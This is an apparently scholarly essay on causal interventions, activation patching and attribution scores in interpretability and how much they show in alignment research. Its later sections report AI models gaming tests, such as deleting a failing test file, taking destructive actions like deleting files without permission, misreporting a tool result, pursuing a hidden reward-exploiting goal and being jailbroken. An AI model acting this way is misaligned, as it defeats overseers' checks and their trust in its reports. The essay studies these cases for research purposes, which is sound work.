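The philosopher James Woodward defines causation in terms of interventions. In his 2003 version, $X$ directly causes $Y$, relative to a set of variables, if some possible intervention on $X$ changes $Y$ while the other variables in the set stay fixed. The intervention must affect $Y$ only through $X$, and it must be independent of any causes of $Y$ that act by other routes. Woodward later stated a condition on the set, called independent fixability, which Baumgartner quotes in full in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. Under this condition, it must be possible to set each variable to any of its values while independent interventions set the others to any of theirs. "Possible" here means not ruled out by definitions, logic, mathematics or metaphysics.

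The activations in the three-unit example meet this condition because a programmer can write any three numbers into memory, replacing the equations that give $a_3 = a_1 + a_2$. A feature $f$ and its vector $h$ do not meet it, because the definition of $f$ fixes its value for each $h$. If $h$ gives a feature value of 2, setting the feature to 5 while keeping $h$ is a contradiction.

Baumgartner, in *The Logical Form of Interventionism*, finds two answers in Woodward's work to what follows when a set of variables fails the condition. In 2003, Woodward treated a claim of direct causation as false if it was impossible to intervene on $X$ or to fix the other variables. By 2008, he treated such a claim as having no clear meaning. Baumgartner also considers a reading that would make such claims true, and points out that every variable would then cause itself, since nobody can change a variable while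 keeping it the same.

Baumgartner's main objection concerns mental causes. Many philosophers hold that a decision is not identical to any brain state but cannot change unless its underlying brain state does. That brain state causes the action that follows, by a physical route that does not pass through the decision. Changing the decision therefore also changes another cause of the action, which Woodward's 2003 definition does not allow, so decisions never cause actions. The same argument would show that a feature never causes an output, because changing the feature always changes the vector, which causes the output.

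In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) replies that such arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. As Baumgartner reconstructs the reply, the revised definitions no longer require researchers to hold fixed whatever underlies or defines a variable. It would be absurd to test total cholesterol while holding HDL and LDL fixed. Likewise, medical researchers testing a drug don't try to keep its chemistry constant while they change the dose.

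Baumgartner answers that these comparisons assume what is in dispute. Total cholesterol is just HDL plus LDL, so it has no effects of its own that its parts could obscure. The philosophers he is criticising think that mental states have causal powers of their own. But no experiment could distinguish a decision that helps cause an action from one that merely accompanies the brain state causing it, because the two cases would differ only if someone changed the decision while holding the brain state fixed. The revised definitions always count the decision as a cause, and Baumgartner argues that they do so without any basis in evidence.

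His answer is less convincing when applied to features, since few researchers think that a feature does anything beyond what its vector does. Saying that a feature caused an output can be shorthand for saying that a certain kind of change in the vector caused it. Woodward's revised definition permits this, but it requires only that some intervention on the feature changes the output, so it does not determine the size or even the direction of the effect. In the two-entry example, the feature counts as a cause whether its effect is +5 or −2.

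### States that no input produces

Patching usually copies an activation from a real run, so the copied value is one that the network does produce. The combination of that value with the others may not be. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show how easily this happens. Let the natural states of two activations fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. One run gives the state $c + (r, 0)$ and another gives $c + (0, r)$, both on the edge. Copying the first coordinate from the first run into the second gives

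$$\hat h = c + (r, r), \qquad \|\hat h - c\| = \sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt2$$

so the new state is about 41% further from the centre than any natural one.

Their general theorem is that if swapping coordinates between members of a set always gives another member, the set must be a Cartesian product, which is Heckman's global condition for free variation. To build any combination of values that the coordinates can take separately, we can start from a member with the right first value, copy in the second value from a member that has it, and continue through the coordinates. Every step stays in the set, so the set contains the whole combination. If the set is also convex, it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

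For any other set, some swaps must produce a state outside it, and the fraction that do depends on the set's shape. If states are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of random swaps of one coordinate produce a state outside it. In the three-unit example, an equation confines the states to a plane, so copying one unit's value from another run always produces a state off the plane unless the two values are equal.

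Grant and colleagues also measured how far three methods move activations from natural ones. The first adds the average difference between two conditions to a vector. The second replaces a vector with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third, distributed alignment search, learns new coordinates for a vector so that swapping some of them between runs changes the answer as a chosen hypothesis predicts. The measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match another set. For all three methods, altered vectors were farther from natural vectors than two sets of natural vectors were from each other, but Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the methods are invalid.

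A departure from natural states can be harmless. If a layer multiplies a vector by a matrix $W$ and $Wv = 0$, then adding $v$ to the vector doesn't change the result. In an example from Grant and colleagues, two quantities rise and fall together, but the later computation uses only the sign of the second. Suppose (1, 1) and (5, 5) both occur naturally. Copying the second value of (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1), which may never occur naturally, but the sign is the same and so is the behaviour. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made, since a change that doesn't affect a layer's output may still mislead someone studying the steps within the layer.

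They call a departure pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Their example has a vector of four numbers, three units and a score that adds the units up:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

A positive score means class A. There are two natural patterns for each class, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the class B patterns should turn them into class A:

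| Pattern | Vector | Units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First B, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, altered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | 0.25 |

Both altered patterns score as class A. The first pattern does so entirely through the third unit, which no natural pattern activates. The second pattern uses the first unit, as one of the class A patterns does, so only the first pattern's success depends on the hidden pathway.

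Grant and colleagues then move the altered vectors to the nearest point between the natural class A patterns. The score falls to zero, which they take as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is not a natural pattern. It lies halfway between two natural patterns that both score above zero. Projection removes both the hidden pathway's activity and the score that makes a natural pattern class A.

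A hidden pathway can also have no visible effect until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class and a context signal. The first altered pattern still gives class A while the signal is low, but switches to the third class once the signal passes 0.75. No natural pattern switches until the signal passes 1.25. Finding every such case would require testing every context, which they consider infeasible.

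### Right answers by the wrong route

Researchers had described a version of this problem two years earlier. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patches that replace a vector's component along one direction instead of a whole activation. Their toy network has three units, and these weights reproduce its behaviour:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

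For every input, the network outputs $x$, which it gets from $h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second unit is connected to the output but dormant, meaning that it does not vary with the input. Suppose we patch from a run with $x = 3$ into a run with $x = 1$, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output rises from 1 to 3. The patch takes information about $x$ from the first unit and changes the output through the second, a combination that no input produces. Because patching $h_3$ has the same effect on the output, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network stores $x$ along the patched direction.

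A score for how completely a patch restores the original answer cannot reveal the mistake, because this patch restores it completely. *Agentic Large Language Models* interprets a score near 1 as a sign that the component is a "sufficient causal mediator" for the information. Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output and patching again. In the toy network, this leaves only $h_2$, which is zero in both runs, so the second patch does nothing. If the second patch had worked about as well as the first, that would have been evidence against an illusion.

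How often this happens in practice was disputed, partly because nobody knows a trained model's true mechanism well enough to check. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, address this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit measures the value along one direction in a later layer and switches on only when that value exceeds the highest value on any benchmark prompt by some margin, so the models' answers on those prompts stay the same. After an intervention, Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off and see whether the answer reverts.

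Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, making verbs agree with their subjects and choosing "he" or "she". They tested whether false successes could be detected by measuring how far the altered vector lies from natural ones. They scored each measure by the chance that a false success ranks as more unusual than a genuine one, so guessing would give 0.5. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural vector and distance from the local surface of natural vectors scored between 0.21 and 0.46, which means the false successes tended to be closer to natural vectors than the genuine ones were. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task.

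Their own test instead reruns the intervention while keeping each neuron in the later layers within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The score was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges. It fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was unnatural. First projecting the later activity towards similar natural runs helped only in some cases.

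Methods that search for an effective intervention are especially vulnerable, because the search rewards any direction that produces the expected answer, however it does so. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways were visible in individual neurons, they produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successes from distributed alignment search. Because these pathways were planted, the figures don't estimate how many exist in ordinary models.

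In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, reassuringly few successful interventions (at most 0.8%) relied on neurons outside their natural ranges. But when Liu and Chen barred the search in Qwen2.5-7B from the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal, about 30% of its successes on the verb task relied on such neurons. These are only candidates for false successes, because nobody knows the model's true mechanism. The check could also miss pathways whose neurons stay within their ranges.

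An intervention therefore shows for certain only what happens in the altered run. To show that a component drives the output in ordinary runs, a researcher also needs evidence that the altered run uses the same mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a combination of results: patching restores the behaviour, removal destroys it, a simpler replacement for the circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on new examples. It lists unnatural internal states among the main risks. In Makelov and colleagues' example, removing the component is a useful extra test because setting the dormant unit to zero would change nothing.

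### Keeping the altered state realistic

Grant and colleagues propose training the search to avoid unnatural vectors. Suppose that an intervention is meant to leave one variable at value $u$ and another at $w$. They average natural vectors from inputs where the variables really have those values, and call the result $h_{CL}$. The search then pays a penalty for missing this target:

$$L_{CL} = \tfrac12\|\hat h - h_{CL}\|^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, h_{CL})$$

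They add this weighted penalty to the usual loss for producing the right answer. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, small weights brought the altered vectors closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version of the penalty used by itself reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with accuracy above 99% in both cases. It also transferred better to classes outside the training set. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when the departures are smaller, and Liu and Chen's distance results support this.

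The penalty also needs natural examples of the target combination. The ten synthetic classes form a two-by-five grid, so every combination has examples. For an unreachable target such as (2, 1, 2) in the three-unit network, there would be no examples to average. The method works best for variables that can already vary freely.

Other researchers only check for unnatural states. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, fits a Gaussian distribution to each component's natural activations and flags a patched activation when its Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread in each direction, exceeds 2. It labels the departure pernicious if the patch also has a large effect. But with the formula as written, a natural vector of 4,096 Gaussian entries would typically have a distance of about 64, so the default threshold would flag nearly everything. Researchers would also expect a genuine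 mechanism to have a large effect.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a better control. In Gemma 3, interventions at the next token position moved the vectors about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence. General disruption therefore can't explain the effect, although a hidden pathway specific to one position still could. The altered vectors also had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, but this is weak evidence, because vectors from different natural runs were even more alike, mostly above 0.997.

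A researcher can avoid unnatural states altogether by changing the input, or by replacing a whole layer's state with one from another run. The table compares these with overwriting, starting from both inputs at 1. The last column is for the network with the extra ReLU term:

| Intervention | Activations | Effect with (2, 1, −3) | Effect with (0, −1, −1) | Effect with the ReLU term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
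| Overwrite $a_1$ with 2 | (2, 1, 2) | +2 | 0 | +5 |
| Overwrite $a_1$, then move to the nearest point on the plane | (5/3, 2/3, 7/3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise $x_1$ to 2 | (2, 1, 3) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Copy all three units from a run with inputs 2 and 1 | (2, 1, 3) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The last three interventions give the same result in every network because each leaves the whole layer in a state that some input produces. The output must then be the one that input gives, so the experiment cannot distinguish networks that behave alike. Overwriting one unit can distinguish them because it moves the layer outside the reachable set. Leaving that set makes hidden pathways possible, but it also lets patching reveal a mechanism, so a rule against all unnatural states would give up much of the method's value.

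In a language model, copying the residual stream at every position of a layer reproduces the other run from that layer on. Researchers more often copy the vector at one position. That vector comes from a real run, but it may not fit the vectors at other positions. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the vector at the last token almost always identifies the whole prompt, so one copied from a different prompt does not match the earlier vectors unless the two prompts differ only in their last token. In that case, the copy again reproduces the other run.

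For prompts that differ in an earlier token, the mismatch depends on the layer. Copying that token's embedding at the bottom of the model is the same as changing the prompt. At higher layers, later positions already contain information from the original token, which can conflict with the copied vector. Patching one position layer by layer therefore starts with a change that a user could make by typing and continues with changes that no prompt can make.

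## What attribution scores can support in alignment research

Researchers looking for the causes of a model's misbehaviour use attribution scores to support four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Changing this component alone would change the output | The gradient for a very small change, or overwriting the component for a larger one |
| This component explains why the model behaves differently on two real inputs | The component's change between the inputs, and evidence that this change affects the output in ordinary runs |
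| Editing or steering this component will change the behaviour and little else | The edit itself, on new prompts, with measurements of other behaviour |
| This component has a low score, so it plays no part | Removing it together with other components as well as by itself |

Evidence that supports one claim can mislead about another. In the three-unit example, raising $x_1$ by one raises $a_1$ and lowers the output by one. The gradient of +2 correctly gives the effect of changing $a_1$ alone, but $a_1$ doesn't explain the fall in output, which comes through $a_3$.

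### Changing one component alone

A gradient suits this claim best, though a researcher still has to specify how the rest of the model is allowed to respond. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied attribution graphs with frozen attention to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, a jailbreak prompt got the model to start answering a dangerous request, but at the end of its first sentence the model wrote "However" and refused.

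The graph suggested that features for the start of a new sentence helped to produce "However". When Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero and kept attention frozen, the model mostly refused outright, without the "However". When they let attention respond to the same change, the model kept complying. Both experiments changed only those features, but only the second shows what the change does when the model runs normally. Changing the input gave similar evidence, since the trick worked somewhat better when the prompt also asked for no punctuation.

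Integrated gradients are less suitable for this claim. In the earlier example of a function that goes flat, the variable gets a score of 1 at $x = 2$, although a small change there has no effect. Arora and colleagues cite a more general theorem that, for some models, complete and linear methods do no better than random guessing at predicting the response to local changes. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

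### Direct contributions in a reward model

A reward model is a network that scores answers, and developers train language models to produce answers that it scores highly. The *reward-lens* library measures how much each block adds directly to the score. The last step of a reward model is linear, and its input is the sum of an embedding $e$ and the blocks' outputs $o_k$. If we treat the final rescaling as fixed, the reward splits into separate terms:

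$$r = w \cdot e + \sum_k w \cdot o_k + b$$

The term $w \cdot o_k$ is the block's direct effect, whereas patching a block also includes its effects through later blocks.

*reward-lens* compared the two measures on a model called Skywork, using a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt from a test of helpfulness. With layers numbered from 0 to 31, the largest values in units of reward were:

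| Rank | Direct contribution | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feed-forward block, layer 31: 5.60 | Feed-forward block, layer 0: 30.31 |
| 2 | Feed-forward block, layer 30: 1.90 | Feed-forward block, layer 1: 11.53 |
| 3 | Feed-forward block, layer 29: 0.91 | Attention block, layer 0: 6.09 |

The rank correlation over all 64 blocks was −0.445. Nadaf, who wrote the library, repeated the comparison with one pair of answers for correctness and one for safety, and did the same for a second reward model, ArmoRM. The correlations averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Each correlation comes from a single pair, so these results show that the two measures can disagree but not how often. The ranking by direct contribution has broader support, because the last feed-forward block was among the top ten for at least 192 of 200 pairs in every test.

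A gradient at a block's output includes the response of later layers, so attribution patching might have matched the patching results much more closely. The comparison therefore doesn't show that gradients fail.

Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since parallel paths can compensate for a late block but nothing later can make up for the loss of an early one. Redundancy can't fully explain the result for the last feed-forward block, because only the rescaling and the linear step come after it. Perhaps that block contributes about the same amount to both answers, so swapping its output between them changes little.

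The large effects in early layers also call for cautious interpretation. For helpfulness, the rewards of the two answers in a pair differed by 6.4 on average, yet patching one block changed the reward by 30. A change that large may mean the patch put the model in a state that neither answer would produce.

### Why one output and not another

Dupre la Tour and Mossing wanted to know which features caused a misaligned completion. They computed the scores on the tokens of the prompt, which was the same for the misaligned and the acceptable completion. The activations on those tokens are therefore identical, and only the gradients differ. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts and $d_i$ the feature's direction. Let $g_t$ and $g'_t$ be the gradients of the log-loss, which falls as a completion becomes more probable, for the misaligned and the acceptable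 completion. The difference between a feature's two scores is the average over the prompt of

$$-\big((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

An attribution score estimates how much a feature's departure from its average raised the probability of a misaligned completion relative to an acceptable one. When the model gives both completions to the same prompt on different occasions, no feature of the prompt can explain the difference, because it comes from random sampling. Researchers could test the estimate directly by setting the feature to its average on the same prompt and measuring both probabilities. For 100 features and 35 pairs of completions, this would take about 7,000 runs.

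Dupre la Tour and Mossing relied on steering instead. They suppressed each feature in the misaligned model and added it to a separate model that behaved well, and GPT-5 graded the results. Many features changed the rate of misalignment in the expected direction. A second study used 148 pairs of completions from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs inappropriately.

The same feature had the highest score in both studies. It is most active on heated political writing, and the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

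Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model comes close to testing whether the feature contributes to that model's behaviour, while adding it to a well-behaved model shows only that it can produce such behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that the two tests can give different results. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the features that were best at inducing misalignment failed to realign models that fine-tuning had misaligned.

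Changing the input can test an explanation more directly. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, though the model can't compute that cosine directly. The prompt said that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The attribution graph suggested that the model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 and division by 5 moved the response away from 0.8.

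When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning consistently ended at the new one. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can compute, it gave the correct answer whatever the prompt suggested. These tests show that the hint explains the difference between real runs. The suppression tests add evidence that the effect goes through the features in the graph, so the two sets of tests together fit the claim well. The researchers caution that the example is somewhat artificial and that they had a clear guess about the result beforehand.

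Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), a safety report, describes a case with a weaker check. A tool returned 492 for a problem whose answer was 491, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491. Some features related to deception were active, so Anthropic computed an attribution graph. The graph indicated that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and that attention to this result outweighed attention to the tool's output. Anthropic concluded that this explained the false report "rather than any intentional deception".

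The graph supports the claim that the earlier calculation contributed to the answer. Ruling out deception would also require showing that no deception feature contributed, and Anthropic reports no intervention that tested this. Deception features were active after the model wrote 491, but activity after a token can't have caused that token. A more direct test would be to suppress such features before the answer and check whether the model still writes 491.

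*Position* (2026), which argues for higher standards of evidence in misalignment research, recommends avoiding the language of intent unless researchers have causal evidence about the mechanism. It recommends that this evidence come from an intervention, not from the activity of sparse autoencoder features. This is a sensible minimum, though an intervention can still test a different claim from the one a researcher makes.

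### Suppressing a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models and to keep this aim secret. One feature represented the biases, and it was active in all 100 short chats tested but in only one of the same 100 texts without chat formatting. In attribution graphs, this feature and several related ones contributed to biased answers.

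Suppressing the features as a group cut the probability of an unrequested rhyme at the end of a poem from about 48% to 12%. In 50 answers to another prompt, about law schools, 42% advised the user to call emergency services if they saw a crime, and 56% encouraged them to vote. Suppression reduced these figures to 6% and zero.

These results support the claim that the group influences the behaviour. They don't explain why the model recommends voting in one chat and writes an extra rhyme in another, since the main bias feature is active in every chat. According to the graphs, features for poetry and law combine with the bias features to produce the particular response.

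Strong suppression can also exaggerate how much a feature normally contributes. When a user asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate", another of the biases. The graph showed a weak contribution from the bias features and stronger ones from features for herbs and other ingredients. Yet pushing the bias features in the negative direction changed the answer to "vegetables".

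Steering the bias features can change a model's answer even when setting them to zero does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chocolate leads vegetables by 3 units, of which the bias features supply 1 and the others 2. Setting the bias features to zero leaves a lead of 2, so the answer stays the same. Setting them to minus three times their original value changes their contribution from 1 to −3, and vegetables win by 1. This change doesn't show that the bias features were the main reason for the original answer.

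### Changing a behaviour and little else

A researcher who wants to correct a model cares less about which component caused past mistakes than about what an edit will do. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* reports large improvements from strengthening features that harmful fine-tuning had suppressed. In models fine-tuned on medical data, strengthening one such feature reduced the rate of misaligned answers as follows:

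| Model | Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | The assistant describing its role | 22.92% | 1.67% |
| Qwen | Safety and consent warnings | 20.74% | 2.50% |
| Gemma 2 | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.50% | 1.25% |

The effect usually carried over to models fine-tuned on other subjects, although those fine-tuned on security data were harder to correct. These results directly support the claim that steering reduces misalignment, but the claim that it changes little else needs separate measurements. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's "provocative" feature, for example, increases two kinds of misbehaviour and also makes the writing more aggressive.

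Researchers often compare a steering direction with random directions of the same length. *SteerCheck* (2026) finds that this comparison is weak evidence that an effect is specific to a concept, because two directions of equal length can disturb a model's output by very different amounts. It recommends comparing directions that shift the next-token probabilities by the same amount.

A stricter comparison rebuilds the steering direction from the same data with some labels reversed. Suppose that a researcher averages the differences between ten pairs of activations, and that every difference is the same vector $d$. Reversing three pairs gives

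$$\frac{7d - 3d}{10} = 0.4\,d$$

Rescaling this to the original length gives the original direction again, so the comparison would show no difference even if the direction had a genuine effect. *SteerCheck* found that real directions built with randomised labels can retain much of the original direction. Its main evidence covers one behaviour (resistance to flattering users with false agreement) and one layer in each model.

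Anthropic measured side effects more thoroughly in its tests on Claude Opus 4.6. It subtracted directions that represent being tested, about as strongly as it could while keeping garbled outputs negligible. For comparison, it also subtracted directions built from pairs of sentences unrelated to testing, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Subtracting one of the test-related directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour in automated audits, especially cooperation with misuse. The comparison directions had much smaller effects, and scores on two sets of biology questions did not change significantly.

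This is good evidence that the direction affects some behaviours more than others, but the reason is less clear. Anthropic points out that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, removing the direction could also make the model worse at spotting harmful requests in real use, rather than only showing how it behaves when it believes a situation is real.

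The effect of a feature can also change sign between contexts. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes cases where an early version of the model took destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Anthropic cut real transcripts just before the action, steered the model and sampled new continuations. Features related to breaking rules made such actions more likely in some contexts but less likely in others, where they apparently drew attention to the violation. An active rule-breaking feature could therefore make the action more or less likely, and an average score over many transcripts could hide both effects.

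Arora and colleagues trained their attribution method on how often a fine-tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, refused requests. Restoring the 1% of weights they selected to their values before fine-tuning was enough to remove refusals while keeping the model's capabilities. The test matches the claim because they made the same edit they had ranked the weights for. One percent is still about 80 million weights, and the other 99% may also play a part in refusal, since restoring a different set might work too.

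### When a low score is misleading

Suppose that two units both copy the input, and that the output adds them but can't exceed 1:

$$a_1 = a_2 = x, \qquad y = \min(1,\; a_1 + a_2)$$

At $x = 1$ the sum is 2, so the output is 1 and both gradients are zero. Removing units gives:

| Units set to zero | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| $a_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $a_2$ only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

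Gradients and single removals both suggest that neither unit matters, although the two together produce the entire output. The single effects add up to 0 instead of 1. Applying integrated gradients to one unit while the other stays at 1 doesn't help, because the output never changes. If both units move from 0 to 1 together, the slope with respect to each is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each unit gets a score of ½.

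Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a similar problem in small transformers trained to sort lists of numbers. Each had four layers with 20 components in total. Unlike the activation scores discussed so far, Ye's scores were based on the size of the loss gradient for a component's weights. Ye compared each component's score with the effect of removing it. The test lists were longer than those in training.

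Some components with high gradients seemed unimportant when removed one at a time, which lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one of the ten trained models, removing them one at a time slightly raised accuracy on average, while removing them together reduced it from 73% to zero.

Ye concludes that gradients overvalue these components, but the joint removals suggest that the group is important, as its gradients indicated, and removing one component at a time was misleading. Other components had low gradients but large effects. When the networks reversed lists instead of sorting them, removing two such components lowered accuracy by 36.4 points on average. Ye had selected them because removing them did more damage than their gradients suggested, so some loss was expected, but its size still shows that a low gradient is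 poor evidence that a component is unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a stricter standard when they break a model's weights into subcomponents. They train their method so that the model still works when any combination of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents is removed, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. In the duplicate example, this standard would keep a researcher from calling both units unimportant.

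Testing every combination is possible only for very small networks. With $n$ components there are $2^n$ combinations, which is about a million for Ye's 20 components and over $10^{19}$ for the 64 blocks in the reward-model comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for damaging combinations, so they could still miss one.

Attribution scores can also miss an influence when the list of scored components is incomplete. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file after its code change made the test fail. A tool that translates activations into text indicated that, on about 10% of the tokens, the model was representing how a grader would judge its work. Anthropic found no corresponding sparse autoencoder feature and suspects that the autoencoder was too small to have learned one. Low scores for every listed feature would therefore not have ruled out that this representation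 affected the model's output, and Anthropic did not test whether it did.

### Attribution as a screen

Many researchers use attribution only to decide which components to test. In the pipeline that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers first locate components that may be responsible for a behaviour and then intervene on them. Using attribution this way involves no causal claim. If it selects an irrelevant component, the intervention will usually reveal the mistake, and the only loss is a wasted test.

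Attribution scores can save a lot of time. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use an autoencoder with about 2 million features, far too many to steer with one by one, so they tested 100 chosen by attribution. They compared these with the 100 features whose activity differed most between the misaligned model and the well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution could steer the models, and their average effect was larger. For the reward models, computing Nadaf's direct contributions took about 10 seconds per pair of answers, while patching every block took about 30 minutes.

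A screen can still miss important components, because saturated and duplicated units can score zero. Testing only the high-scoring components will never reveal these misses. In the earlier tests on the robot-control model π0.5, the gradient missed layers where patching had a substantial effect.

Attribution scores also miss inactive features, because gradient times activation gives them a score of zero. Measuring activation relative to its average helps only if the feature is usually active. When Lindsey and colleagues studied the prompt that tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph couldn't show why the model hadn't refused sooner, since the features that would have triggered a refusal were inactive or weak. They had to form a hypothesis and test it, and they found that switching on a feature for requests to make a weapon, at ten times the strength it later reached, could make the model refuse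 immediately.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They write that if their methods revealed no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model was safe.

Researchers can estimate how much a screen misses by also testing a random sample of low-scoring features. If they steer with 300 of these features and none has an effect, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of low-scoring features would have one. Among 2 million features, that could still include up to about 20,000. Testing features one at a time would also miss duplicates, so some tests should remove whole groups of low-scoring features at once.
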